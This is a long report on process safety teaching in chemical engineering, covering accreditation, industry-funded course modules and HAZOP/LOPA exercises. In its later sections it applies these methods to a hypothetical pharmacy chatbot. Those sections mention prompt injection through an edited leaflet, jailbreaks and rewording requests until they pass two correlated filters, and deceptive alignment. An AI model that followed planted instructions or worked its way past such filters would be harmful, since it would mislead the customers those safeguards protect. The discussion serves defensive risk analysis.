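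In February 2010, while the new wording was under discussion, SAChE published a more detailed model, with eight recommendations for what graduates should know. Harding and colleagues list them, and they include inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard instead of adding protection against it, and proficiency in at least one procedure for identifying hazards. The criteria mention none of the eight recommendations, but departments can use them as guidance.

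The clause also doesn't require anyone to check what students have learned. ABET makes programs measure seven general student outcomes, such as the ability to solve complex engineering problems, but process hazards are only a required topic in the curriculum. For example, according to *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (White, 2026), the chemical engineering program at the University of California, Davis, uses two safety assignments as evidence for ABET that its students meet the general outcome on ethical and professional responsibility.

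Davis does far more than the clause requires. At first it taught most of its process safety in one required fourth-year design course, but it now covers it in three required courses, starting in the first year. In one of them, three of the 17 lectures are on safety. Health and safety also count for 10% of the grade on the final design report. About half of the students take an elective that covers the T2 accident, while a required course uses a different accident to illustrate reactive hazards.

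Other departments can satisfy the same clause with much less. In 2023, departments that only spread process safety across other courses were more likely than those with a required course to expect no understanding of particular skills, and the levels they did expect were lower. This surprised Ford and colleagues, because a department can set equally high expectations with either approach. Departments that care more about safety may be more likely to create a separate course, so the comparison doesn't prove that such a course raises standards.

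Lack of space in the degree is a common reason for doing less. Among respondents whose department had no required course, 24 said process safety was hard to fit into the core curriculum. One said the department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. A stricter rule would have forced such departments to drop something else, and AIChE might have found it much harder to get them to agree.

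A vague clause can still help keep safety in the curriculum. An accredited program has to show reviewers that its curriculum covers hazards, so it can't easily drop the subject when an interested professor retires or the degree loses credits. The surveys don't measure this effect, because they record what departments teach, not what they would have cut without the clause.

### The CSB in late 2026

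The CSB was still operating in late 2026, although the White House had tried to close it with a fiscal year 2026 budget proposal that would have ended its regular funding. JOIFF's *USA*, a news item from an industrial emergency-response organization, reports the argument that the CSB's work overlaps with that of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress instead provided about $14 million in a bill that became law on January 23, 2026. According to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*, the bill passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15.

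That money covered the agency only until September 30, 2026, and the administration still wanted to close it, according to a June wire story, Maui News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. The CSB nevertheless kept publishing. In September it released a report on a 2025 furnace explosion at a Shell plant in Pennsylvania, which gHale (2026) summarized in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*. In November it repeated a warning about equipment for shutting off leaks remotely. The CSB's recommendations to EPA and OSHA on the subject had been open for more than two years, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026).

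Closing the agency would not affect the hazards clause, which belongs to ABET. It would affect teaching, because many instructors depend on the CSB's accident videos. In 2014, 68% of departments with process safety courses used the videos. By 2023, 89% of those with a required course did. Instructors could presumably keep using the existing videos, but the CSB would produce no new ones and could no longer ask AIChE and ABET for changes after an accident like T2.

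## Teaching materials paid for by industry

A department that has to cover process hazards needs teaching materials, and in the 1980s there were very few. Ford and colleagues note that engineers in industry had plenty of reference books on process safety, but none suited undergraduates. CCPS and its member companies spent the next three decades producing materials that did, mostly free of charge.

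### What CCPS supplied and when

Louvar dates SAChE to 1985, counting from CCPS's first education work, while other sources give 1992, when the membership program called SAChE started.

CCPS's simplest teaching aid was a book of safety-related homework problems for courses throughout the degree, which its Undergraduate Education Committee published in 1990. The committee gave away both the problems and a separate book of solutions. A department could use them with very little effort. Someone teaching thermodynamics could assign one problem without giving up a lecture or working out the answer.

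Crowl and Louvar's textbook came out the same year and made a full course practical. It saved instructors work, but it was an ordinary commercial textbook, so it didn't save students money. In 2023, 89% of the 38 departments that used a textbook in their required safety course used this one.

SAChE began with 37 member institutions, later grew to more than 100, and developed about 70 modules. AIChE's *Design*, a catalogue page, describes several dozen of them, many of which fit into a single lecture. The largest is a set of 31 presentations with speaker notes, taken from courses that two professors had taught for over ten years, so an instructor who had never studied process safety could teach a whole course from it.

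Free materials did not guarantee heavy use. According to AIChE's *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education*, only a few hundred students a year took SAChE courses before AIChE overhauled the program in 2016. Yet in a 2014 survey, 58% of departments with process safety courses used SAChE materials. Both figures could be right, because instructors could show the slides in class without registering students with AIChE.

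### The Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative

The overhaul was part of the Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative (UPSLI), which the AIChE Foundation launched in 2016 with company donations. It pays for the online SAChE courses, faculty workshops, and two-day student bootcamps taught by engineers from industry. The ultimate goal is for every new chemical engineering graduate to pass the required SAChE certificates, according to AIChE's *Undergraduate Process Safety Learning Initiative*.

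The idea came from companies. Members of CCPS's advisory board had complained that new hires knew too little about process safety. AIChE's *Dow Makes Leadership Gift to Launch Major Process Safety Education Initiative* gives as a second reason that ABET had begun to require the subject but universities had no standard curriculum for it. The accreditation rule probably gave departments a reason to want the free materials, and the materials probably made the rule easier to satisfy.

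Chevron gave the first money for rewriting the courses, and Dow helped launch all three parts of the initiative. LyondellBasell (2018), a large plastics and chemicals company, reported giving $750,000 in 2017. Wacker, another chemical producer, committed to several years of support and offered to host a faculty workshop at its plant in Tennessee (AIChE, *WACKER Chemical Corporation Supports Process Safety Education Initiative*, 2017).

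### One module in detail

The module on chemical reactivity hazards covers the kind of accident that destroyed T2 Laboratories. In the older version, instructors received about 100 linked web pages, with graphics, videos and extra slides, to present in class or assign for self-study. The pages began with three major accidents and then explained how a reaction gets out of control. Later sections covered laboratory tests for reactivity hazards and ways to design a safer plant. The module ended with a ten-question quiz.

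The current version is an online course that students take alone in about two and a half hours. According to AIChE's *SAChE®* course page, the first unit again covers three accidents and defines the hazard. The second covers how uncontrolled reactions cause harm and where in a plant they might occur. In the third, students learn to use a compatibility matrix, a grid showing which pairs of chemicals react dangerously if mixed. They also match each type of hazard with suitable safeguards.

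To finish an AIChE online course, a student generally has to pass a final assessment and fill in an evaluation form, and can then print a certificate. Under the system that AIChE replaced in December 2025, three failed attempts at a quiz locked the student out, but AIChE's help page explained that the student could get back in by logging out, logging in again, and declining the offer to resume.

A student who completes this course should be able to recognize that a process like T2's might run away. Nobody at T2 recognized this, so the skill would have been valuable there. But most of the listed objectives are to describe, identify or match things. None is to calculate whether a cooling system can remove heat as fast as a reaction produces it, or to choose the pressure at which a rupture disk should burst. Students would have to learn those skills in another course.

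### Certificates issued and learning shown

AIChE had awarded more than 216,000 SAChE certificates by January 2022, with 765 universities taking part. A later AIChE fundraising page, *Safety and Ethical Practice*, lists 318,464 certificates and 831 universities.

These totals count courses completed, not people. A department that requires 16 courses produces at least 16 certificates per student, so 318,464 certificates could represent fewer than 20,000 students if every department were that demanding. The true number of students is probably much higher, because few departments require so many. In the 2023 survey, 94 departments reported how many of the 36 courses available in 2022 they required:

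| SAChE courses required | Share of departments |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 1 to 5 | 34% |
| 6 to 15 | 20% |
| 16 or more | 9% |

Students also tend to take the easier courses. In 2022, the five introductory courses accounted for 36% of all completions, while the 18 least popular advanced courses accounted for 19%.

AIChE's flyer *The Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE) Certificate Program* (2012) told students that completing a module "displays knowledge of the material presented". This is true in a narrow sense, since the student has passed a quiz on it. But a pass doesn't show what the student knew beforehand, would remember a year later, or could apply to a real design. A certificate may not even show that the student took the quiz. Ford, Aurand and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs*, report a warning from a panel of instructors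 that students who can hand in all their certificates at the end of term are likely to falsify some.

Someone asked the same panel how online modules that students take alone could teach process safety, when the subject is about design and needs discussion and open-ended problems. The question led the researchers to reanalyze the 2023 survey. Departments that required six to 15 SAChE courses were more likely than those that required none to expect students to apply or analyze what they learned, by an average of 9 percentage points across ten process safety topics. The pattern did not hold for departments that required 16 or more, but there were only eight of them.

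The survey is weak evidence for the modules because it did not test students, and because departments that care about safety may both require more modules and expect more. The researchers suggest that the modules cover the basics and free class time for harder work. City College of New York does roughly this in *CHE 31400 Introduction to Process Safety*, which requires students to earn four introductory certificates before the course begins.

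The University of Michigan hosts a free alternative called SAFEChE, whose modules use real accidents as the setting for calculations taught in ordinary chemical engineering courses. Hirshfield and Barr (2022), in *Assessing Embedded Process Safety Curriculum Within Core Chemical Engineering Courses*, surveyed students before and after a year in which they used up to three of the modules. Overall, the students did not think about safety significantly more often or feel significantly more confident about safety tasks afterward. Second-year students gained confidence on two of 17 tasks, but Hirshfield and Barr tested all 17 tasks in each of three year groups, and chance would produce about two or three significant results in that many tests.

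The study was small, with about 50 complete responses each time, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also measured confidence rather than skill. Still, Barr runs SAFEChE and had reason to hope for a better result, which makes the finding more credible. The surveys of SAChE call for more caution, because an AIChE employee helped write them and Crowl himself helped write the 2023 survey. Their figures may still be right, but people without a stake in the materials have done little to test them.

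### Who pays and who chooses the cases

The companies that fund SAChE run plants like the ones it describes. Their executives also help raise and oversee the money. The chair of the AIChE Foundation's board is a professor, but the vice chair is the chief executive of American Air Liquide, an industrial gas company, and the past chair is the retired head of Chevron Phillips Chemical (AIChE Foundation, 2025). Jim Fitterling co-chaired the campaign that paid for UPSLI while he was Dow's chief operating officer, according to AIChE's *Dow COO Jim Fitterling Presented the “Doing a World of Good” Medal*.

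Individual authors seem to have had a lot of say over the content of the older modules. Many were professors, and others worked for or had retired from companies such as Dow, Bayer, Monsanto, and Rohm and Haas. AIChE states that sponsoring companies will help develop the curriculum for the bootcamps.

The Bhopal module is the clearest example of a conflict of interest. It includes a detailed account of the accident by a Northeastern University professor, a set of slides, and a 16-minute video that Union Carbide made about the disaster and the company's own investigation of it.

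How the water got into the tank matters a great deal to the company's reputation. A report commissioned by Union Carbide blamed a disgruntled employee who deliberately connected a hose. Others think that water leaked in while workers were washing nearby pipes. The sabotage theory draws attention away from decisions such as the Indian subsidiary's use of carbon steel for vent piping where the approved design called for more expensive stainless steel. An instructor who shows only the video gives students the company's account of its own disaster, though the catalogue does disclose who made it.

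Other modules are less favorable to industry than one might expect, and they cover both regulation and bad corporate decisions. According to the module on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where a fire killed 167 people in 1988, proper application of OSHA's process safety regulations would have eliminated every problem identified there. A set of short case histories lists poor management among the causes of accidents at named companies. The introductory online course teaches students to distinguish between codes, standards and regulations.

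The modules seem to have much less about whether the regulations are strict enough, who should pay after an accident, or how companies lobby. None of the catalogue's descriptions mentions legal liability. The omission may be innocent. Engineers wrote the modules for engineering courses, and a professor with no industry ties might have left out the same topics.

Inherently safer design is a harder case. One module, by a retired Rohm and Haas engineer and a retired CSB engineer, teaches that removing one hazard can introduce another and that designers must weigh the trade-offs. This is sound engineering, but a company could also use it to argue against a law requiring safer designs, so students should hear from supporters of such laws too.

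The CSB's videos provide some balance because a government agency makes them and no company can veto their conclusions. In 2023, 89% of departments with a required safety course used the videos and 63% used SAChE courses, so at least half used both.

But government materials can't replace everything industry supplies. One instructor complained that the CSB mostly documents failures and leaves out what a company was doing well. Another struggled to find real plant diagrams for hazard exercises, and a third mentioned the "reluctance of industry to share meaningful examples". Companies own most of this information, so a curriculum that refused all help from them would lack it.

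### Drug companies and medical students

Medicine has much more experience with this kind of conflict. *Teaching medical students how to interact with the pharmaceutical industry* (Farah and Bilszta, 2022) cites a review in which 70% to 100% of medical students in their clinical years had had some contact with drug companies. Almost two-thirds of students thought gifts and meetings with sales representatives would not bias them. They were probably wrong, because other research has found that marketing affects what doctors prescribe.

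Policymakers have responded partly by calling for more teaching. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked member states to require training about drug promotion for health professionals, but did not explain how medical schools should fit it in. Farah and Bilszta found only 11 studies of such teaching. The courses lasted from 40 minutes to 14 hours. In some, students role-played a sales visit or looked for violations of WHO's advertising criteria in real brochures.

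All 11 studies reported success, at least in the short term, but the reviewers did not assess the studies' quality, and none measured effects on patients. The benefits may also fade. In a Turkish study, students became more skeptical of drug companies after the course, but some of that skepticism had worn off four years later, after they had worked alongside senior doctors who dealt with the companies. In three of the 11 studies, drug company representatives helped to teach the course. The representatives know the sales techniques well, but they may have left some things out.

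In the United States, the Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education lets drug companies help pay for accredited courses for practicing doctors but bars them from choosing the content or speakers. A 2010 federal law also requires drug and device makers to report their payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the reports.

Process safety does not seem to have comparable evidence or rules, partly because bias is easier to detect in medicine. Researchers can use prescribing records to check whether doctors who met a company's representatives prescribe more of its drugs, but there is no similar record of the design choices of engineers who took a SAChE course.

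The incentives also differ. A drug company profits directly when a doctor prescribes its product unnecessarily, but a chemical company gains nothing by hiring an engineer who can't recognize a runaway reaction. The interests of sponsors and the public are close on technical content, but diverge on how much safety is worth paying for and who should decide. Medicine's experience is a reason to be careful about sponsored teaching on those questions.

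### AI companies and donors

Company-funded teaching about AI falls between these two cases. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, a US union, announced an academy to train schoolteachers in using AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The union runs the academy, which gives it some independence from the sponsors. But the sponsors sell the kind of product that the teachers are learning to use, so the arrangement is closer to drug marketing than SAChE is. The risk of bias is greatest when the teaching covers whether a school should buy these products at all.

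Anthropic also runs a fellowship, with cohorts in 2025 and 2026, that pays people to do AI safety research for several months, mentored by its staff. This resembles UPSLI more closely. The company provides expertise and computing power that many universities lack, and it has an interest in a supply of well-trained researchers. The arrangement may steer fellows toward problems the company considers important. Someone who wants to study whether AI companies should be building more powerful models, or whether their lobbying weakens regulation, may need a different sponsor.

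Donors can have a stake as well. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has given major funding to BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs online AI safety courses. One of the grantmaker's main funders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. The intellectual stake is probably more important than the financial one. The grantmaker has long treated catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a priority, so courses it supports may give less space to people who think discrimination or surveillance deserves more attention.

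There is a strong case for accepting industry money when a course would not exist without it. Chemical engineering departments had few teaching materials on safety until industry helped, and few machine learning departments could pay for large experiments on current models themselves. Companies also know about failures that outsiders never see. A funder with strong views may be the only one willing to support a new subject before universities take it seriously.

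The case against industry-funded teaching materials is stronger in AI than in chemical engineering. SAChE gets its funding from many companies, and most of its content is settled science that a professor can check against a textbook. AI safety has fewer large funders and much less agreement about which risks matter most, so a sponsor's choice of topics can shape what students think the subject includes. Pooling money from several companies would make it harder for any one of them to promote its own products, but it would not remove interests they share, such as avoiding costly regulation.

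A machine learning department could reduce the problem by adopting medicine's rule that sponsors may pay but not choose the content or speakers, and by telling students who paid. It would also need accounts of AI failures produced by someone other than the company responsible, as chemical engineering departments have in the CSB's videos.

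## Hazard analysis as a course exercise

In a hazard analysis exercise, students study a design and look for ways it could fail, ideally before anyone builds it. Chemical engineering courses often use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team review that a consultant recommended to T2 Laboratories. The method originated in the 1960s at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026).

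### The steps of a HAZOP

A HAZOP team goes through a design piece by piece and asks how each piece could depart from what its designers intended. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The team chooses one section of the process, usually a pipe or a vessel, and marks it on a diagram of the plant's piping and instruments.
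2. The designer states the intent, meaning what the section should do and under what conditions.
3. The chair combines a guide word with a property such as flow or temperature. "No" and "flow" give the deviation "no flow".
4. The team lists possible causes of the deviation.
5. It works out the consequences.
6. It lists the safeguards already in the design and judges whether they are enough.
7. If they are not, it records an action and names the person responsible.

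The team then takes the next guide word, and moves to another section when it has used them all. The seven traditional guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". "As well as" covers contamination, "part of" covers a mixture with an ingredient missing, and "other than" covers something completely different, such as the wrong chemical.

A typical team has five to eight people, including designers and the people who will run the plant. The chair should be independent of the company that will operate the plant, and at least one member needs the authority to approve expensive changes. The guidelines recommend half-day sessions because the work gets tedious. They also advise against solving difficult problems in the meeting, because its purpose is to find them. Teams should write down safeguards even where nothing needs to change, so that nobody later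 removes one without knowing what it was for.

### A cooled reactor with no cooling flow

Suppose a team is studying a reactor like T2's. The section is the pipe that carries water to the cooling jacket. The intent is to supply enough water, once the reactor reaches 360°F, to remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it. The guide word is "no" and the property is flow. The causes and actions below are illustrations, not findings about T2.

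| Cause of no flow | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action and person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water valve sticks closed | Reactor overheats. Above about 390°F a second reaction begins and the vessel bursts | Operator watches the temperature. Rupture disk opens at 400 psi, which is too late | Add a second valve on a separate pipe (design engineer) |
| Water main loses pressure | Same | Same. A second valve on the same main would not help | Add a water tank with its own pipe to the jacket (design engineer) |
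| Operator forgets to open the valve | Same | Written procedure | Open the valve automatically at high temperature (instrument engineer) |
| Any of these | Same | Same | Test the mixture at higher temperatures, then redesign the relief system (process engineer) |

Students are most likely to get the rupture disk entry wrong, because the disk is a real safety device and they may list it without checking how much it protects. It gives almost no protection here, which students can see only by comparing its 400 psi setting with the pressures inside the vessel. The reactor normally ran at about 50 psi, according to the University of Michigan (2021) teaching module on the accident.

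Filling in the consequence column takes knowledge that the guide words don't provide. T2's chemist had never heated a test batch above 380°F, so a HAZOP team at the company might have written "temperature rises" and missed the second reaction. But a careful team would have noticed that nobody knew what happened at higher temperatures, which would have led them to the last action in the table.

The same deviation can call for a much weaker response in another plant. The New South Wales guidelines include a sample study of a unit that recovers kerosene by boiling and condensing it. When the team considered a loss of cooling water to the condenser, it asked whether the unit needed a backup supply, and later analysis found that it did not. The heat in that unit comes from a gas furnace, which an alarm can shut off. T2's reaction made its own heat, so there was no external heat source to shut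 off.

### Layer of protection analysis

HAZOP does not address how likely an accident is, as Bagajewicz, in *HAZOP Studies*, reminds design students at the University of Oklahoma. Companies often examine the worst deviations further with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which CCPS and companies including Dow developed in the 1990s. The analyst estimates how often the initiating event (the failure that starts the accident) occurs, and multiplies this by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

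accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose the reactor loses its cooling water once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. After the HAZOP, the owners install a backup supply that fails 1 time in 10 and a better relief system that fails 1 time in 100. The reactor should then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years on average.

Whether this is good enough depends on how many people the explosion would kill. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, propose targets based on guidance from the UK safety regulator. They divide the regulator's figures by ten because a site may have about ten hazards of similar size, and set stricter targets for new sites than for existing ones.

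| Deaths | Target, existing site (per year) | 0.0001 compared with target | Target, new site (per year) | 0.0001 compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | meets it | 0.00001 | 10 times too high |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 2 times too high | 0.000005 | 20 times too high |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 10 times too high | 0.000001 | 100 times too high |

If the explosion would kill one person at a new site, the owners still need a safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10, or a way to make cooling failures ten times rarer. If it would kill ten, the extra safeguard may fail no more than 1 time in 100. One consulting firm proposed these targets. UK companies set their own, and Stanley and colleagues have seen similar sites use targets that differ by orders of magnitude. Students should therefore learn both to check a number against a target and to ask where the target came from.

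The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently of each other and of the initiating event. When they don't, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) recommends a fault tree, a diagram that traces how combinations of failures lead to an accident. If both supplies in the example draw on the same water main, a loss of pressure there disables both. The backup then gives no protection against that cause, so the frequency is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times higher.

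*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a realistic case in which a fuel tank could overflow and explode, as one did at Buncefield, England, in 2005. One possible cause is a level gauge that sticks or reads low. The tank's high-level alarm normally fails 1 time in 10, but it takes its reading from the same gauge. Chambers, who works for the UK regulator, therefore does not count the alarm as protection against that cause.

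The case also shows how a student who analyzes only one cause can badly underestimate the danger. Chambers lists five ways the tank could overflow. The worst alone produces explosions 60 times as often as the target allows, and all five together produce them 219 times as often.

### How students do on the exercise

Nearly all departments covered process safety in capstone design by 2022, but this doesn't mean that all their students did a HAZOP. Instructors' expectations, reported in the 2023 survey, are more informative. Ford and colleagues found that, among process safety skills, instructors expected the most of students in identifying hazards and in process hazard analysis, the family of methods that includes HAZOP, and the least in codes and standards.

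At the University of California, Davis, students practice hazard analysis twice. In a fourth-year design course, they analyze one piece of equipment that the instructor assigns. Later, each capstone team analyzes part of its own design, usually the part that the instructor considers most hazardous. Teams also write a summary of the main hazards and how to reduce them.

White reports grades on the first assignment for two groups of students. In the earlier group of 60, over 93% met expectations for choosing deviations, finding causes, and summarizing major incidents and safeguards, but only about two-thirds met them for working out consequences and suitable actions. In the next group, over 95% met expectations in all of these areas. The average score on an identical exam question about HAZOP and safeguards rose from 64% to 85%.

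White suggests that the earlier students did worse partly because they had spent their first year learning remotely during the pandemic. The later group had also practiced on two safety questions in a midterm exam. Capstone teams from two earlier years averaged about 90% on their HAZOP reports. These are an instructor's grades for the program's own students. White doesn't compare the hazards the students found with a list from experienced engineers, so a student could get a good grade for a sensible table that leaves out the most dangerous deviation.

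Comments from the 2023 survey suggest that this may happen. One instructor said that students often can't think of a single way for flow in a pipe to reverse, partly because the theory they learn doesn't cover it. An experienced engineer might immediately think of a pump stopping and liquid from a high tank draining back through it. Another instructor said that students get some practice with HAZOP and LOPA but lack the background to understand cause and effect. The earlier Davis group was also weakest at this. An instructor with no plant experience may have the same trouble.

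Teachers who can't get real plant diagrams can use simplified systems, though these give students fewer connections to examine. A second University of Michigan (2021) module assigns a HAZOP of a batch reactor that runs at 175°C and about 500 psi, with a cooling jacket like T2's. Students receive some of the information and a warning that not every guide word will be relevant.

Fogler (2019) reports in *An Initiative on Safety Across the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* that only 12 to 14 of 120 to 130 seniors took the university's elective safety course. Fogler responded by putting a safety module in every core course.

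AI tools now make the exercise harder to grade. *AI Tools in Safety*, a page from a process safety course, suggests using them to start a HAZOP table from a plant diagram, if the company's data-sharing rules allow it. This could save a working engineer time, but a completed table handed in as homework is no longer good evidence that the student can imagine reverse flow. Instructors may need to run part of the exercise in class.

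### A HAZOP of a chatbot

A customer asks a hypothetical pharmacy chatbot about a medicine. A search tool finds the medicine's leaflet, and a language model uses it to write an answer. Two filters check the answer for dangerous advice before the customer sees it.

A class could start with the connection between the search tool and the model. Its intent is to give the model the current leaflet for the medicine the customer asked about. Five of the traditional guide words produce useful deviations:

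| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No leaflet arrives | Search tool times out | Model makes up a dose | Block answers when there is no leaflet |
| Part of | Leaflet lacks its warnings | Software cuts off long documents | Answer omits a dangerous drug interaction | Check that the warnings are present |
| As well as | Leaflet contains extra instructions | An attacker has edited it | Model follows the attacker's instructions | Restrict who can edit leaflets |
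| Reverse | Customers' messages enter the leaflet collection | Software saves chats in the same database | One customer's details appear in another's answer | Store chats separately |
| Other than | Leaflet is for another medicine | Two medicines have similar names | Customer gets the right dose of the wrong drug | Ask the customer to confirm the name |

The method works here because information flows through the system much as liquid flows through a plant. Engineers have adapted it to information flows before. The hydropower study applied guide words to the sensor readings and control signals of a dam's spillway gates. SHARD, an older variant, was designed for computer systems, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rewords its guide words for a robot that assists in breast screening. According to that paper, the results depend on how creatively the analysts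 think, so machine learning students may face a version of the reverse flow problem.

Machine learning courses have one advantage over chemical engineering courses, because students can build a small chatbot and draw an accurate diagram of it themselves instead of having to persuade a company to share one.

The guide words are less useful for the language model itself. The intent of a cooling pipe is a flow rate, so "less" has a clear meaning. The intent of the model is something like "give a helpful and accurate answer", and it isn't obvious what "less" or "reverse" would mean for that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most failure modes in advance, and considers this assumption a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings and can make errors that their own output conceals. Unlike a stopped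 pump, which shows up as a lack of flow, a made-up dose can look exactly like a correct one.

### Failure mode analysis and system-theoretic process analysis

Two other methods could fill some of the gaps. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts work out how each component could fail and what would happen if it did. According to the New South Wales guidelines, FMEA is good at finding single failures but poor at finding combinations. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts it to AI with a list of failures in data, models, tools and organizations, including mislabeled training data, software interfaces that change without warning, and staff who trust automated output too much. Students could use the list as prompts where guide words don't help.

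A student can complete an FMEA table without knowing much about the failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives a sample entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but doesn't. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the likelihood as low but not zero, and the chance of detection as extremely low. An engineer could check the likelihood of a valve failure against maintenance records. Nobody has comparable records for deceptive alignment, so that likelihood rating is a matter of opinion. An instructor could ask students to mark which ratings are based on data.

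System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) deals with accidents in which no component breaks. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions or inadequate control. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The analyst then asks when giving, withholding, or mistiming a command would be unsafe, and works out what could lead a controller to make that mistake.

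In the pharmacy, one controller is the pharmacist who can switch the chatbot off. Suppose a manufacturer withdraws a leaflet but the pharmacist's screen shows only the chatbot's response time. The pharmacist will probably leave the chatbot running. The search tool, model and filters all work as designed, so an analyst could easily miss the problem in an FMEA, but STPA includes an explicit check of the feedback the pharmacist gets.

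Researchers have begun to apply STPA to the most advanced models. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a published scenario and concluded that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive safety requirements. One requires the system to detect when a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards were built for, and then to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

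Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that developers of machine learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, partly because both require a lot of time and expert help. They propose having language models do some of the work, with people checking the critical steps. Until hazard analysis is more common in industry, instructors will have few professional examples to show students.

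### When two filters miss the same things

LOPA carries over to machine learning less well than HAZOP does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that for AI systems, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It notes that the layers' failure rates can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently, a condition the fuel tank's alarm did not meet.

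Suppose each of the pharmacy's two filters misses 10% of dangerous answers. If their errors are unrelated, the second filter also misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of dangerous answers reach customers. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% reach customers. If it misses everything the first missed, 10% reach customers and the second filter adds no protection. For a chatbot that drafts 1,000 dangerous answers a year, customers would see 10 of them in the first case and 100 in the last.

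There are reasons to expect a result worse than 1%. If both filters learned from similar examples, for instance, both may miss a dose written in words instead of digits. The result could also be better than 1% if the second filter is especially good at catching what the first one misses.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with a beta factor, the fraction of failures whose cause is common to both devices. With a beta factor of 10%, about 1% of dangerous answers would get past both filters for a shared reason and another 0.8% by coincidence. The total is nearly twice the rate given by multiplying the two filters' miss rates.

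Programmers encountered the problem decades ago, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write the same program separately and found that the versions failed together more often than they would have by chance. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), researchers recently repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents. The versions still shared many failures, even though the agents used 23 models and three programming languages.

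Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

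Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, despite having no publicly stated connection.

These studies tested answers to questions rather than safety filters, so they don't show how often two filters would miss the same dangerous answer. There is less direct evidence on that. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier study of seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules. The researchers could not determine which kinds of defense tend to fail together, because the answer changed with how they labeled the results.

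A designer choosing a second filter should consider whether it makes the same errors as the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that researchers should often prefer a safety technique that fails in different ways from the others, even if it fails more often. In the pharmacy example, the first filter misses 10% of dangerous answers. If the second filter misses 20%, but its errors are unrelated to the first filter's, 2% get past both. If it misses only 10% overall, but half of what the first one misses, 5% get past both.

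Machine learning students can directly measure how often two safeguards fail together. Chemical engineering students usually can't, because they would have to overheat many real reactors. A machine learning class could run two filters on 1,000 dangerous answers and count how many each one misses and how many both miss. If each misses 100, an overlap of about 10 would suggest that their errors are unrelated, while an overlap of 60 would mean that the second filter adds much less protection than it seems to.

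The measured overlap applies only to the kinds of answers in the test. An attacker can keep rewording a request until the answer gets past both filters, whereas a cooling valve sticks without anyone trying to get past the relief system. A class should therefore include answers that students get while trying to beat the filters. The overlap may also change when the pharmacy replaces the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) warns that AI is advancing so quickly that past failures may be a poor guide to future ones, so the class should repeat the test with each new model.

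## Required competencies and hospital visits in physician training

In medicine, hazard analysis often starts after something has gone wrong. In a root cause analysis, a team works backward from an event that harmed a patient, or nearly did, to the hospital conditions that allowed it. ACGME, which accredits US residencies, requires them to involve residents in root cause analyses or similar work, using real or simulated events. It promotes safety training by setting the competencies that residents must acquire, and from 2012 to 2025 it also sent visitors to the hospitals where residents work to ask them and their colleagues what happened in practice.

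### The six core competencies

The competencies that ACGME approved in 1999 apply to every specialty, from psychiatry to heart surgery:

- medical knowledge
- patient care, including skill in carrying out procedures
- communication with patients and colleagues
- professionalism
- practice-based learning and improvement
- systems-based practice

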